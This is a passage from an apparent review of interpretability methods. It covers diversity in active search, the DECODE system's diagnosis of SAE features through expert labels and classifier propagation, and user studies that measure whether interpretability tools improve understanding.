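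Nguyen and Garnett measured what a search loses by avoiding this. They compared two methods that look ahead, using simulated searches for items of nine kinds, with 500 checks per search. One method maximised the number of finds. The other gave each further find of the same kind a smaller reward, so that m finds of one kind were worth log(1 + m) in total.

| Search | Method | Relevant items found | Total reward, which favours variety |
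|---|---|---|---|
| Drug compounds | Maximise finds | 415 | 13.8 |
| Drug compounds | Diminishing rewards | 269 | 23.4 |
| Research papers | Maximise finds | 459 | 32.5 |
| Research papers | Diminishing rewards | 434 | 34.5 |

For the drug compounds, a reward of 13.8 from 415 finds is about what a search would get by dividing its finds evenly among three of the nine kinds and missing the rest. The wider search's reward of 23.4 from 269 finds corresponds to about six kinds. By this rough measure, it covered twice as many kinds with 35% fewer finds. With research papers, where the kinds were journals and conferences in neighbouring fields, even the method that only counted finds spread them quite evenly, and searching for more variety reduced the number of finds by only about 5%.

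Legal document review provides some evidence that the conflict can disappear. Lawyers often use software that shows them the documents most likely to be relevant, much as greedy active search does. *FOMO* (2021) reports that this method covered the topics in a collection about as well as training a classifier on randomly chosen documents. In *Is there something I'm missing?* (2020), finding 80% of the relevant documents seemed to be enough to find all the topics.

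But a lawyer's search continues until few relevant documents are left. A search that finds a random 80% of the relevant documents will entirely miss a three-document topic less than 1% of the time. If it finds 30%, as active search did in the simulation with 250 checks, it will miss the topic 34% of the time, and a search that favours familiar topics would do worse. Analysts of neural networks usually stop after a tiny fraction of the data, so they have more reason than lawyers to worry about missing whole topics.

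### Ways to keep a search broad

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of every sample for random items. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated a recommender system and found that adding random items to greedy recommendations made them more varied and better on average, because the random items gave the model more information about what users liked. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che, 2025) found that the best share of random items depends on how many recommendations the system makes between updates and how that number changes over time.

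Random items are less effective at finding something rare. If an analyst makes 50 of 250 checks at random, the chance of seeing an example of a kind that makes up 1% of the data is about 39%, but only 5% for a kind that makes up 0.1%. In the message simulation, making 50 of the checks at random would also have reduced the number of relevant messages found from 196 to about 158, assuming the other 200 checks were as productive as before. But the analyst can use the random items to estimate how common the relevant cases are.

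Diminishing rewards direct the search more deliberately. Suppose the analyst has found 20 surnames and one brand name, that A would be another surname and that D would be another brand name. Multiplying each probability by the extra reward gives

A: 0.91 × [log 22 − log 21] ≈ 0.04

D: 0.22 × [log 3 − log 2] ≈ 0.09,

so the tool should show D, even though it is probably irrelevant. The drawback is that the method has to know the number of kinds in advance, and the analyst has to say which kind each find belongs to. Taking turns between the kinds is easier to implement and has the same drawback. On the drug compounds, a simple version of it achieved about half of the improvement in reward.

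When nobody knows what kinds of items a dataset contains, a tool can group them automatically. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) does this to find a classifier's confident mistakes, which uncertainty sampling tends to miss. The method groups inputs by their features and by the classifier's confidence, then divides the checks between groups that have already revealed mistakes and unexplored groups. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of pale cats and dark dogs might confidently label pale dogs as cats.

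Spreading the checks out is not enough by itself. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) tested a method that ignores labels and covers the data set as evenly as possible in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*. The method never beat random choice, because the rare concepts they wanted made up so little of the data.

Measures of coverage can also mislead. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, examined an earlier method that looks for confident mistakes throughout the data. On all four of their data sets, the method scored lower on its own measure of coverage than simply checking the items the classifier was least sure about. The measure rewarded any mistake close to confidently classified items, so a search could score well by collecting many easy, low-confidence mistakes. A tool with high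 coverage may therefore have missed the mistakes that matter.

DECODE, by Kim and colleagues, changes its selection rule over time. It shows typical items first, then uncertain ones, and finally ones on which several classifiers disagree. One of the experts who tried it still asked for a random sample of the confidently classified features as a check.

### What would have to hold for activations

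Active search will work as well on activations as on messages only if relevant snippets lie close together. Messages about fever share words, and the tool in the message studies measured similarity by wording. Snippets that activate the typo unit because of a surname may be grouped by subject, with those about footballers near other sports snippets and those about judges near other legal ones. Labelling a snippet about a footballer would then do little to help the tool find one about a judge. Before relying on the tool's suggestions, an analyst could check whether the known cases are closer to one another than to random snippets.

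Coleman and colleagues used the vectors that trained networks produced for each image to search for 611 rare concepts. The rarest appeared in one image in 50,000. Many of the concepts formed clusters even though the networks had not learned them as categories. A search that looked only at the nearest neighbours of labelled images found almost as many examples as one that scanned every image, with up to a thousand times less computation.

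In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing this problem in language models. They trained classifiers to recognise groups of online comments from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, or from SAE features of those activations. The classifiers learned groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, from a few hundred labels. For two groups defined by readers' reactions, "disagree" and "sad", the classifiers improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments that readers disagree with probably have less in common, so the clustering that active search needs may exist only for some groups.

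Uncertainty sampling did better on the "disagree" group than random choice or methods that aimed for variety. With 250 labels out of about 12,500, the best classifier reached 86% accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues measured classifier accuracy rather than the number of relevant comments found, so their results support uncertainty sampling on activations more than they support active search.

Their labels also came from the data set, whereas an analyst would have to supply them. An analyst can quickly see that a message mentions a fever, but deciding why a unit fired on a snippet is harder, and a wrong label misdirects later suggestions. The analyst also needs a first relevant case. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) points out that finding one example of a very rare class can use up all the labels an analyst has time for. The simulation supplied the first message, and a third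 of the messages in the user study were relevant. For a rare behaviour in a network, the first case will more likely have to come from a text query, a marked region or a known error.

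## Extending a few judgements to thousands of features

The classifier that helps a tool choose what to show next can also label all the items the analyst never sees. These labels let an analyst describe a whole SAE after a couple of hours' work. They are reliable only if the analyst would give the same label to items the classifier treats as similar, and if the labelled items cover enough of the data for the classifier to learn the boundaries between categories. DECODE, Kim and colleagues' system for diagnosing SAE features, relies heavily on both assumptions.

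### Five diagnoses in three stages

An explanation can be unreliable because the SAE produced a feature with no clear meaning, or because the explainer model described the feature poorly. Fixing the SAE requires retraining it, but a better prompt may be enough to fix a poor explanation. Experts who use DECODE therefore give each feature one of five diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Meaning | Source of the fault |
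|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE |
| Well explained | The explanations match the pattern in the examples | None |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Explainer |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | SAE |

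Kim and colleagues applied DECODE to all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They divided each feature's activating examples into four bands by activation strength and drew five examples from each band. Three language models each wrote an explanation of the feature, and every explanation received fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

DECODE also measures how far the three explainers agree. It splits the explanations into phrases and groups the phrases that have similar meanings. If an explanation has p phrases, each has a weight of 1/p. A group with phrases from e of the three explainers then scores

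(e − 1) / 2 × (total weight of its phrases),

and the feature's consensus score is the sum over all groups, divided by three. Suppose one model explains the typo unit as "misspelled words", another as "informal messages", and the third gives both phrases. Each group scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the consensus is 0.5. If all three models wrote only "informal messages", the consensus would be a perfect 1, and all three would be wrong.

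The expert works through three stages:

1. **Structural soundness.** DECODE pairs up features whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, and the expert decides whether each pair divides a concept sensibly. All other features pass automatically.
2. **Explanation adequacy.** The expert decides whether a feature's explanations match its examples. Features with an average score below 0.35 go straight to the next stage.
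3. **Failure attribution.** The expert chooses between missed syntax, missed context and noisy activation, or decides that the explanations were right after all.

In each stage, a classifier learns from the expert's labels. It receives eight numbers for each pair in the first stage and 11 for each feature in the other two, including summaries of the scores, the consensus and the activations. It does not receive the text of the examples.

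### The "sta" and "state" features

DECODE paired features 13143 and 13256 because they were similar. For each feature in a pair, the tool displays eight examples, two from each band of activation strength, with one feature's set above the other's. One of the experts, P1, saw that feature 13143 fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 fired only on "state". Feature 13143 seemed to cover every word starting with "sta" except "state". P1 considered this boundary arbitrary and labelled the pair as incoherent splitting. That label removed the pair from the later stages and became training data for the classifier, which later labelled pairs that P1 never opened.

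Neither feature looks faulty on its own. "References to 'state'" is an accurate explanation of feature 13256, so scoring explanations one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar case in a smaller Gemma model. One feature fired on tokens starting with S, but not on "short", where a separate "short" feature fired instead. Switching off the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's tendency to name S as the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter. P1 could only read examples, so a similar experiment on "state" would be a useful check.

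Chanin and colleagues' case also suggests that DECODE's similarity threshold could exclude some splits. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, which they found with a separate classifier. If the two features' own directions are about as dissimilar, DECODE would never show such a pair to an expert. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, so DECODE's experts may have found few splits partly because of the threshold.

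### Typical, uncertain and disputed items

Each stage goes through DECODE's three sampling phases. The classifier's uncertainty estimates are unreliable when there are few labels, so DECODE begins by dividing the items into 20 clusters (30 in the last stage) and showing the most typical item from each. The expert then moves on to uncertainty sampling. In the final phase, the tool shows items on which the main classifier is confident but two other types of classifier disagree with it, which can catch some of its confident mistakes.

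Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain why typical items should come first. In their simplest example, 80% of the data is easy to learn and 20% is hard, and a label teaches the classifier a tenth as much about the hard part as about the easy part. With m₁ labels in the easy part and m₂ in the hard part, the error is

0.8 e^(−m₁) + 0.2 e^(−0.1 m₂).

Favouring the easy part gives a lower error than dividing the labels in proportion to the size of each part when there are fewer than about five labels in total. Above that number, favouring the hard part is better. Experiments on photographs followed the same pattern, although real classifiers need many more labels before favouring the hard part becomes better.

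The expert decides when to move between phases, using a chart of how many predictions changed after each round of labelling. Stable predictions can still be wrong, though. Another expert, P3, treated a sudden jump in the chart as a reason to reconsider the latest label. This can catch careless labels, but it could also lead an expert to change a correct label to match a classifier's wrong prediction.

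At the end of each stage, the expert applies the classifier's predictions to the remaining items. The expert can start with the most confident predictions, but by the end of the last stage every feature has a diagnosis.

### From about a hundred features to 16,384

Three experts with between one and three years' experience in interpretability each completed the process after a 30-minute tutorial.

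| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels given | 138 | 167 | 168 |
| Minutes spent | 127 | 112 | 132 |
| Features with a final diagnosis by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| **Totals after propagation** | | | |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

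More than 99% of each expert's final diagnoses are propagated labels. In all three sets of totals, roughly half the features are well explained and about 45% are noisy. However, Kim and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold partly to balance the number of features that pass the second stage against the number that don't, which may partly explain the near-even split.

The experts' totals for the rarer diagnoses differ widely, by a factor of 17 for missed syntax. P1 diagnosed missed context by hand in two features, and the classifier extended that diagnosis to 729 others.

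### How the labels scored

To check the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set of the 233 features to which at least one expert had given a final diagnosis by hand. One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled these features independently. The author then read the model's reasons and settled on a final label for each, without seeing the experts' labels.

The measure of agreement is macro-F1. For each diagnosis, precision is the share of features given that diagnosis that have it in the reference set, and recall is the share of features with that diagnosis in the reference set that received it. The F1 score combines the two:

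F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the five F1 scores, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. The reference set has only 16 cases of missed syntax and 11 of missed context. Someone who never used those two diagnoses could still be right about 206 of the 233 features, or 88%, but their macro-F1 could not exceed 0.6. This weighting exposes neglect of rare diagnoses, but it also means that a handful of features with those diagnoses can noticeably change the score. Some researchers use the same name for a different formula, which *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) found can give misleadingly high scores on unbalanced data.

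| Labels tested | Share of tested features labelled by hand | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0% | 0.36 |
| One expert, manual and propagated | 36–45% | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 67–74% | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 100% | 0.62 |
| One expert, manual only | 100% | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, propagated only | 0% | 0.23–0.29 |

The combined score of 0.62 includes no propagated labels. When the experts' labels were combined, a manual label replaced any propagated one, and every feature in the reference set had at least one manual label. The score therefore measures how well three people's own judgements matched the author's, and its apparent large improvement on automation is not evidence about the other 16,151 features.

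In the rest of the table, scores also rise as manual labels replace propagated ones. Combining all three experts' manual labels replaced 420 propagated labels, which changed 259 diagnoses and gained a net 158 correct ones. Majority voting on the 33 features with more than one manual label gained only nine.

The propagated labels scored below the automatic baseline. This comparison is imperfect because the baseline score covers all 233 features, while each expert's propagated score covers only the features that expert had not labelled. Still, the classifiers may have labelled unseen features no better than a fixed rule would have.

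The propagated labels may well be more accurate across the whole SAE than these scores suggest, though nobody has measured by how much. Kim and colleagues point out that their sampling method favours ambiguous features, so the reference set is unusually hard for a classifier. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues, 2019) showed in a simulation that testing a classifier on ambiguous items, those near its decision boundary, strongly underestimated its accuracy.

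The reference labels are uncertain too. The author spent about eight hours on them, or two minutes per feature, which is more time than the experts had. But the categories came from the author's own project, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect the author's interpretation and are not independent ground truth. A score of 0.62 may therefore reflect reasonable disagreements as well as mistakes. The experts also disagreed with each other, mainly about how strictly to separate well-explained features from noisy ones. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.48 to 0.66.

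### Correcting the totals with a random sample

Judging a random sample of features would show how accurate the propagated labels are, and could also correct totals computed from them. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) found that error-prone labels can badly distort totals even when most of the labels are right. In one data set, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy, but its estimate of misinformation's prevalence was off by nine percentage points on average. Adding expert labels for 100 randomly chosen items removed nearly all of this bias.

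In the simplest version of their method, every item has the same chance of selection, and the corrected share is

(share according to the classifier) + (share according to the expert in the sample − share according to the classifier in the sample).

P1's classifier labeled 43.5% of all features as noisy. Suppose P1 then checks 100 random features. If the classifier labeled 43 of them as noisy and P1 labels only 33 as noisy, the corrected estimate is 43.5 − 10 = 33.5%.

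The precision of this estimate depends on how often P1 and the classifier disagree. If they disagree on 22 of the 100 features, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, hardly better than using the 100 manual labels alone. If they disagree on six, the margin is about five points. Judging by the pace of the sessions, checking 100 features would take P1 roughly two more hours.

The three experts' classifiers also produced three propagated labels for every feature. *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of correction to several error-prone sources at once.

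### What the experts caught

The experts outperformed the automatic baseline mainly in recognising noisy features. The baseline identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and called 58% of them well explained. Each expert's labels, including the propagated ones, identified between 67% and 87%. Anyone who used only the features that the baseline called well explained would therefore include many meaningless ones.

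The baseline did better on the other two large groups. It found 77% of the incoherent splits (the experts found 23–44%) and 84% of the well-explained features (the experts found 55–75%). It counted a feature as well explained if its average score was above 0.35, which is unusually lenient given that guessing scores about 0.5. A stricter threshold would presumably have caught more noisy features but rejected some good explanations.

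All three experts' totals suggest that the SAE causes more failures than the explainers do, which Kim and colleagues take as a reason to retrain the SAE before rewriting prompts. But some features may look noisy only because of how DECODE selects examples. An expert who saw 20 examples from all four bands might call a feature noisy if, like Paulo and colleagues' food feature, it had a clear meaning only at its strongest activations.

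### Reading the explanation first

DECODE highlights the phrases its explainers agree on, which can influence how an expert reads the examples. P1 and P3 looked for a pattern in the examples before reading the phrases, but P2 read the phrases first. For feature 10361, P2 saw the phrase "missing", found few matches in the examples and rejected the explanation. In the next stage, P2 noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the diagnosis to well explained. P2 reversed two other rejections in the same way.

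Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first suggestion. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but DECODE would also hide the more worrying kind of anchoring, because its third stage revisits only the features that an expert rejected in the second. If a plausible phrase had persuaded P2 to accept a bad explanation, no later step would have revealed the mistake.

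*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports strong effects of this kind in a much larger experiment on ordinary text. In it, 410 crowd workers assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. Their majority labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 had chosen when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's choices. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster. GPT-4 also appeared far more accurate when the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, with its average F1 score rising from 0.47 to 0.79.

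Experts may be harder to sway than crowd workers. The person who wrote DECODE's reference labels judged each feature before consulting the model's reasons, which gave some protection from anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that protected its annotators in the same way, by showing them the model's answers only after they had given their own. DECODE could also hide the explanations until the expert has written down a pattern.

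### Teaching a classifier a visual concept

Propagation can work considerably better when the question is simpler. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a tool that trains a small classifier to recognise one visual concept, such as "shadow" or "stripes". The tool cuts images into patches and runs them through the network under study. The classifier then uses the network's activations to score each patch from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain the concept.

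The researchers tested ConceptExtract on 2,533 patches of road scenes with obstacles such as boxes, dogs and toy cars. The user labelled ten patches with the concept and ten without it, then four of each in each of three further rounds, making 44 labels in all. The data set already had labels for the individual objects, so the reference answers did not depend on anyone's interpretation of an explanation.

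For "standard objects", about 80% of the 100 highest-scoring patches contained the concept. The classifiers also beat a version that relied on uncertainty sampling. Users of the interface chose their own patches, looked for confident mistakes and could mark the exact part of a patch that contained the concept, but Zhao and colleagues could not say which of these made the difference.

Toy cars were much harder. Even a classifier trained on every patch was right less than half the time beyond its top 50. The main problem was the activations, which came from a network trained only to separate obstacles, road and background. That task gives a network little training in distinguishing a toy car from a dog. With activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier, precision in the top 50 rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for toy cars and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs.

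DECODE's classifier may face the same difficulty. Its 11 numbers summarise how well the explanations scored and how much they agreed, but explanations that miss a prefix could produce nearly the same numbers as explanations that miss a topic. In that case, more labels would not help much, but information about the text of the examples might.

ConceptExtract also relies less on its propagated labels, because it uses only the 50 highest-scoring patches to see where the network makes mistakes. In one example, a user noticed that the road-scene network sometimes missed obstacles in the shade of trees, and trained a "shadow" classifier to find more such patches. The network performed worse on these images. Zhao and colleagues then added artificial shadows to the training images, which raised the overlap between predicted and actual obstacles from 50.6% to 53.1% for this network and from 57.4%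 to 58.6% for a second one.

The classifier may have missed some shadows despite its high precision among the top patches, but the user only needed enough examples to test a suspicion. Users of DECODE could likewise apply only the most confident labels and leave the other features undiagnosed.

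## Whether complete tools improve understanding

Developers often report that their exploration tools improve understanding, but they use "understanding" for five different outcomes. A person can feel informed about a model, answer questions about it, predict its behaviour, find a fault in it, or correct the fault. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. If a spam filter rejects legitimate emails that contain typos, one analyst might spend an hour with a map of the filter's activations and feel well informed without noticing the problem. Another might switch off features one at a time until a rejected email gets through, but never learn that the last feature responded to typos.

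### What each kind of study can show

| Outcome | What a study has to measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Ratings and comments | Whether the person is right |
| Answering questions about the model | Scores on questions with known answers, compared with another tool or none | Whether the person would have thought of the questions |
| Predicting its behaviour | Predictions about new inputs, with and without the tool | Whether the person knows the cause |
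| Finding a fault | How many people find a fault that only the researchers know about | Whether they would find less obvious faults |
| Correcting a fault | The model's performance on new data before and after the change | Whether anyone understood the fault |

The ConceptViz ratings show only that students felt informed. The tests of example images measured how well people could predict single units. The first AnchorViz study tested how well people could find faults, because the researchers had created the classifier's blind spots themselves. The scores for DECODE's experts come closest to measuring how well people can answer questions, although one person judged which answers were correct.

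None of these outcomes by itself shows whether a tool samples well. A complete tool combines a rule for choosing examples with a display, a search box, written explanations and often a way to change activations. If its users do better than users of another tool, any of these could be the reason. To isolate the effect of sampling, researchers would have to keep the interface the same and vary only the rule for choosing examples. Monadjemi and colleagues came close when they gave some participants a map with active-search suggestions and others the map without them. The studies below compare whole tools, or different ways of presenting the same information, so they can't separate the effect of sampling from that of the rest of the design.

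### Ratings and preferences

*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) is a website that trains a small network while the user watches. Animated pulses show activations moving forward through the network and error signals moving back, and each weight changes when the error signal reaches it. The researchers asked 31 graduate students to try NeuroViz and six other visualization tools in random order, for five to seven minutes each, and then to rate them all.

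NeuroViz had the highest average usability score, 81 out of 100, followed by TensorFlow Playground with 78. The other five scored between 60 and 67. NeuroViz also had the lowest rating for mental workload and the highest for trust. The statistical tests were stricter than necessary because the researchers corrected for the six comparisons twice, multiplying each p-value by six and also dividing the significance threshold by six. With only one correction, NeuroViz was significantly better than every tool except TensorFlow Playground on both usability and workload.

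These results show that students liked NeuroViz, but the study did not test what they learned. All of them had already studied neural networks, so they may have enjoyed seeing familiar ideas animated. The tools also have different purposes. Netron, which came last, displays the structure of a finished network and doesn't train anything. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks, but the question covered all seven tools.

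People's preferences can also differ from what they find informative. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people mock-ups of how an image model might justify its identification of a bird. The mock-ups used heatmaps, lists of concepts, or patches of training images, and each type came in four versions:

- a static display
- a slider that hides less important parts
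- labels that appear when the user points at part of the bird
- menus for editing the bird and seeing how the prediction changes

Participants preferred the labels to both the static display and the editing menus. Half of them found editing overwhelming, but 20 of the 24 said it helped them understand the model's reasoning in general. Six used it to work out what the crossed-out items in the concept lists meant. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly among the four versions. Each session with a display lasted only about two minutes, and because the displays were mock-ups, the study can't show whether anyone learned something true about a real model.

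Editing is also a form of sampling, because the user chooses which inputs to try. Six menus with two options each give 2⁶ = 64 versions of the bird. In 61 of the 72 trials with editing, participants tended to make one change at a time and undo it before making another. This makes the effect of each change easier to see, but someone who works this way sees at most seven of the 64 versions. They would not notice if the model changed its answer only when the wing and the head both changed colour. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that people might keep editing until the display matches what they already believed.

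Better ratings don't reliably lead to better decisions. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh et al., 2026) reviews earlier research on explaining AI systems and concludes that explanations can change users' experience and trust, but often make almost no difference to over-reliance on AI or task performance.

### Answering questions about language models

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) did test knowledge in *PatchLens*. PatchLens is a website that lets people without technical training experiment on language models with up to 405 billion parameters. It uses two interpretability methods. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer and token into the words they come closest to predicting. Activation patching copies the activations at one layer and token from one run of the model into another.

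In the paper's main example, a user enters two prompts that stop just before naming a landmark's city, the first about the Eiffel Tower and the second about the Colosseum. The user then drags the cell for layer 20 at the last token of the landmark's name from the first prompt's grid to the second's. The model's answer to the second prompt changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the copied activations were enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts, but it doesn't show that the model stores the information only there.

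The researchers randomly assigned people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular website that teaches how language models are built. They analysed results from 61 participants, who took a 13-question test after using the tool they were assigned.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
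| Rating of own understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. This result makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely, but the study could reliably detect only differences of 2.2 points or more, so it doesn't settle which tool teaches better. One question used the term "weights", which PatchLens's tutorial doesn't teach. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 points out of 12. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI to begin with. Participants weren't tested beforehand, so the scores don't show how much either group learned.

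PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group did, although they answered fewer questions correctly. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Self-ratings may therefore help identify which users of a tool understand more, but be a poor way to compare two tools.

PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, compared with one among Transformer Explainer users, partly because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with one already loaded. Many of the new prompts also followed patterns from the tutorial. In one tutorial prompt, for example, the speaker claims to have told the model a favourite colour earlier, and users wrote versions about a favourite pet or their mother's name. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people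 explore more when a tool has shown them what kinds of questions to ask. That is useful for designers, but the number of prompts people write doesn't measure how much they understand.

In an earlier workshop, thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook, and nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting with their own prompts. One looked for gender stereotypes with a list of pairs such as "king: queen" that ended in "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the last layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". A single prompt is a sample of one, and the student chose it while looking for the effect. Another student wrote more variants than they could read. PatchLens makes each experiment easier to run, but its users face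 the same problem because it still patches one place in one pair of prompts at a time.

Lincroft and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zhao et al. (separate from the work on ConceptExtract) that compared interactive tutorials with static versions of the same material and with no tutorial. Each participant studied one of four topics. Interaction improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. On language models, scores fell in every condition, including the one with no tutorial.

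Zhao et al. suggest that language models are harder to learn about than the other topics. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have represented language models badly, since it let people change the words of a sentence but didn't show the model's internal activity. Either idea could explain why the tutorial didn't help, but not why people who never saw it got worse. Tiredness or a harder second test could have lowered everyone's scores. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that interaction harms understanding of language models, though it gives no sign that interaction helps.

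### Predicting behaviour

Few of these studies test whether people can predict what a model will do with a new input, although that would directly measure how well they understand the model. The LAPEX study in the section on overview and detail came close, since participants had to say how to change an image so that the classifier would label it differently. In a similar test with PatchLens, people could use the tool, then read new pairs of prompts and predict whether a particular patch would change the answer. Researchers would need to include patches that don't change the answer, because someone who has seen only successful examples might predict a change every time.

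### Finding a fault

*VIME* (2024), by Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues, describes a tool for models that make a series of decisions. The researchers tested it on one model that identifies aggressive drivers from how they cross an intersection, and another that forecasts the end-of-day physical abilities of people with multiple sclerosis. VIME samples many sequences from the model and displays them as bands connecting one step to the next, with thicker bands for more common paths. It doesn't show activations. The analyst can filter the sequences, for instance to cars that stop just before leaving the intersection.

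VIME generates sequences by sampling from the model. It draws a starting state s₀ from the model's probabilities P(s₀), then draws each later state from P(s′|s), the probability of moving from state s to state s′, until the sequence ends. If so few sequences match the analyst's filters that the estimated error exceeds 0.05 at 80% confidence, VIME displays a warning, and the analyst can click a button to draw more from the model. For a single proportion, meeting that standard requires up to about 164 items.

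In the paper's driving example, the model gives a 2.9% chance that a car slows from over 50 mph to a complete stop within two seconds, which is physically impossible. The real data contain only 15 cases of cars stopping at that point. Drawing more sequences from the model would measure more precisely how often it makes this mistake, but only the real data can show that it is a mistake.

Fourteen graduate students with machine learning experience compared VIME with Google's What-If Tool, which the researchers had adapted to handle sequences. Each student recreated an assigned scenario with both tools, in varying order, then chose one to explore with freely. Twelve chose VIME, and one of the other two later switched to it.

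Students using VIME noticed weaknesses. One spotted the impossible stops, and another pointed out that the driving model had no information about the colour of the traffic light. The What-If Tool was better for examining a single sequence, because VIME users had to keep adding filters until only one sequence was left.

Participants clearly preferred VIME, but the evidence that it helps people find more faults is weaker. Das Antar and colleagues analysed what participants said and did, but did not count the errors found with each tool. The assigned driving scenario was about cars stopping as they leave an intersection, so it led participants directly to the impossible stops. VIME could also generate many new sequences, while users of the What-If Tool had to edit existing ones by hand. That difference in sampling may have mattered a good deal, but the study can't show this because the tools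 differed in so many other ways.

The students also lacked the background to judge some of the results because none had expert knowledge of driving behaviour or multiple sclerosis. They often accepted the training data without questioning its quality.

### Correcting a fault without recognising it

The most relevant study for model internals is *From Attribution to Action*, by Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026). They asked eight machine learning researchers and engineers to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Participants used a version of SemanticLens that breaks CLIP's activations into SAE features.

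For each image, the tool ranks features by how much they contributed to the prediction. It calculates the contribution as

R = a × ∂y/∂a,

where a is the feature's activation and ∂y/∂a is how quickly the prediction's score y changes as a changes. The participant can read a feature's description, look at images that strongly activate it, and then move a slider m between −1 and 1. The new activation is

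a′ = a(1 + m).

In one example, a feature for "woman" has an activation of 3.3 and a contribution of 7.1, so the score rises by about 2.2 for each unit of activation. Setting m to −1 switches the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubles its activation to 6.6. The tool then reruns the prediction.

Each participant did two tasks, each with two images. In the first, words written over a photograph caused CLIP to misclassify it. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's prediction towards a lower-status job, such as from doctor to nurse. Participants first inspected the features without being able to change them. They got access to the sliders once they had begun to form ideas about the cause or had stopped making progress.

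| Result | Text overlay | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

(The paper's table gives the last average as 1.3, but the individual counts and the text give 1.5.)

All eight participants corrected both faults, but three of the 16 corrections came from people who had not identified the responsible feature. One participant fixed the text-overlay error on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem. Another strengthened features for bananas and cities until CLIP gave the right answers, without identifying the feature that responded to the text. Only one participant understood what the slider did. Most of the others thought it adjusted the model's weights or retrained it.

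Changing activations gave people a better reason for their conclusions. Before they had the sliders, the two participants who strongly trusted the explanations did so because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. Five also noted limits to what they had shown, such as the possibility that changing one feature affects others.

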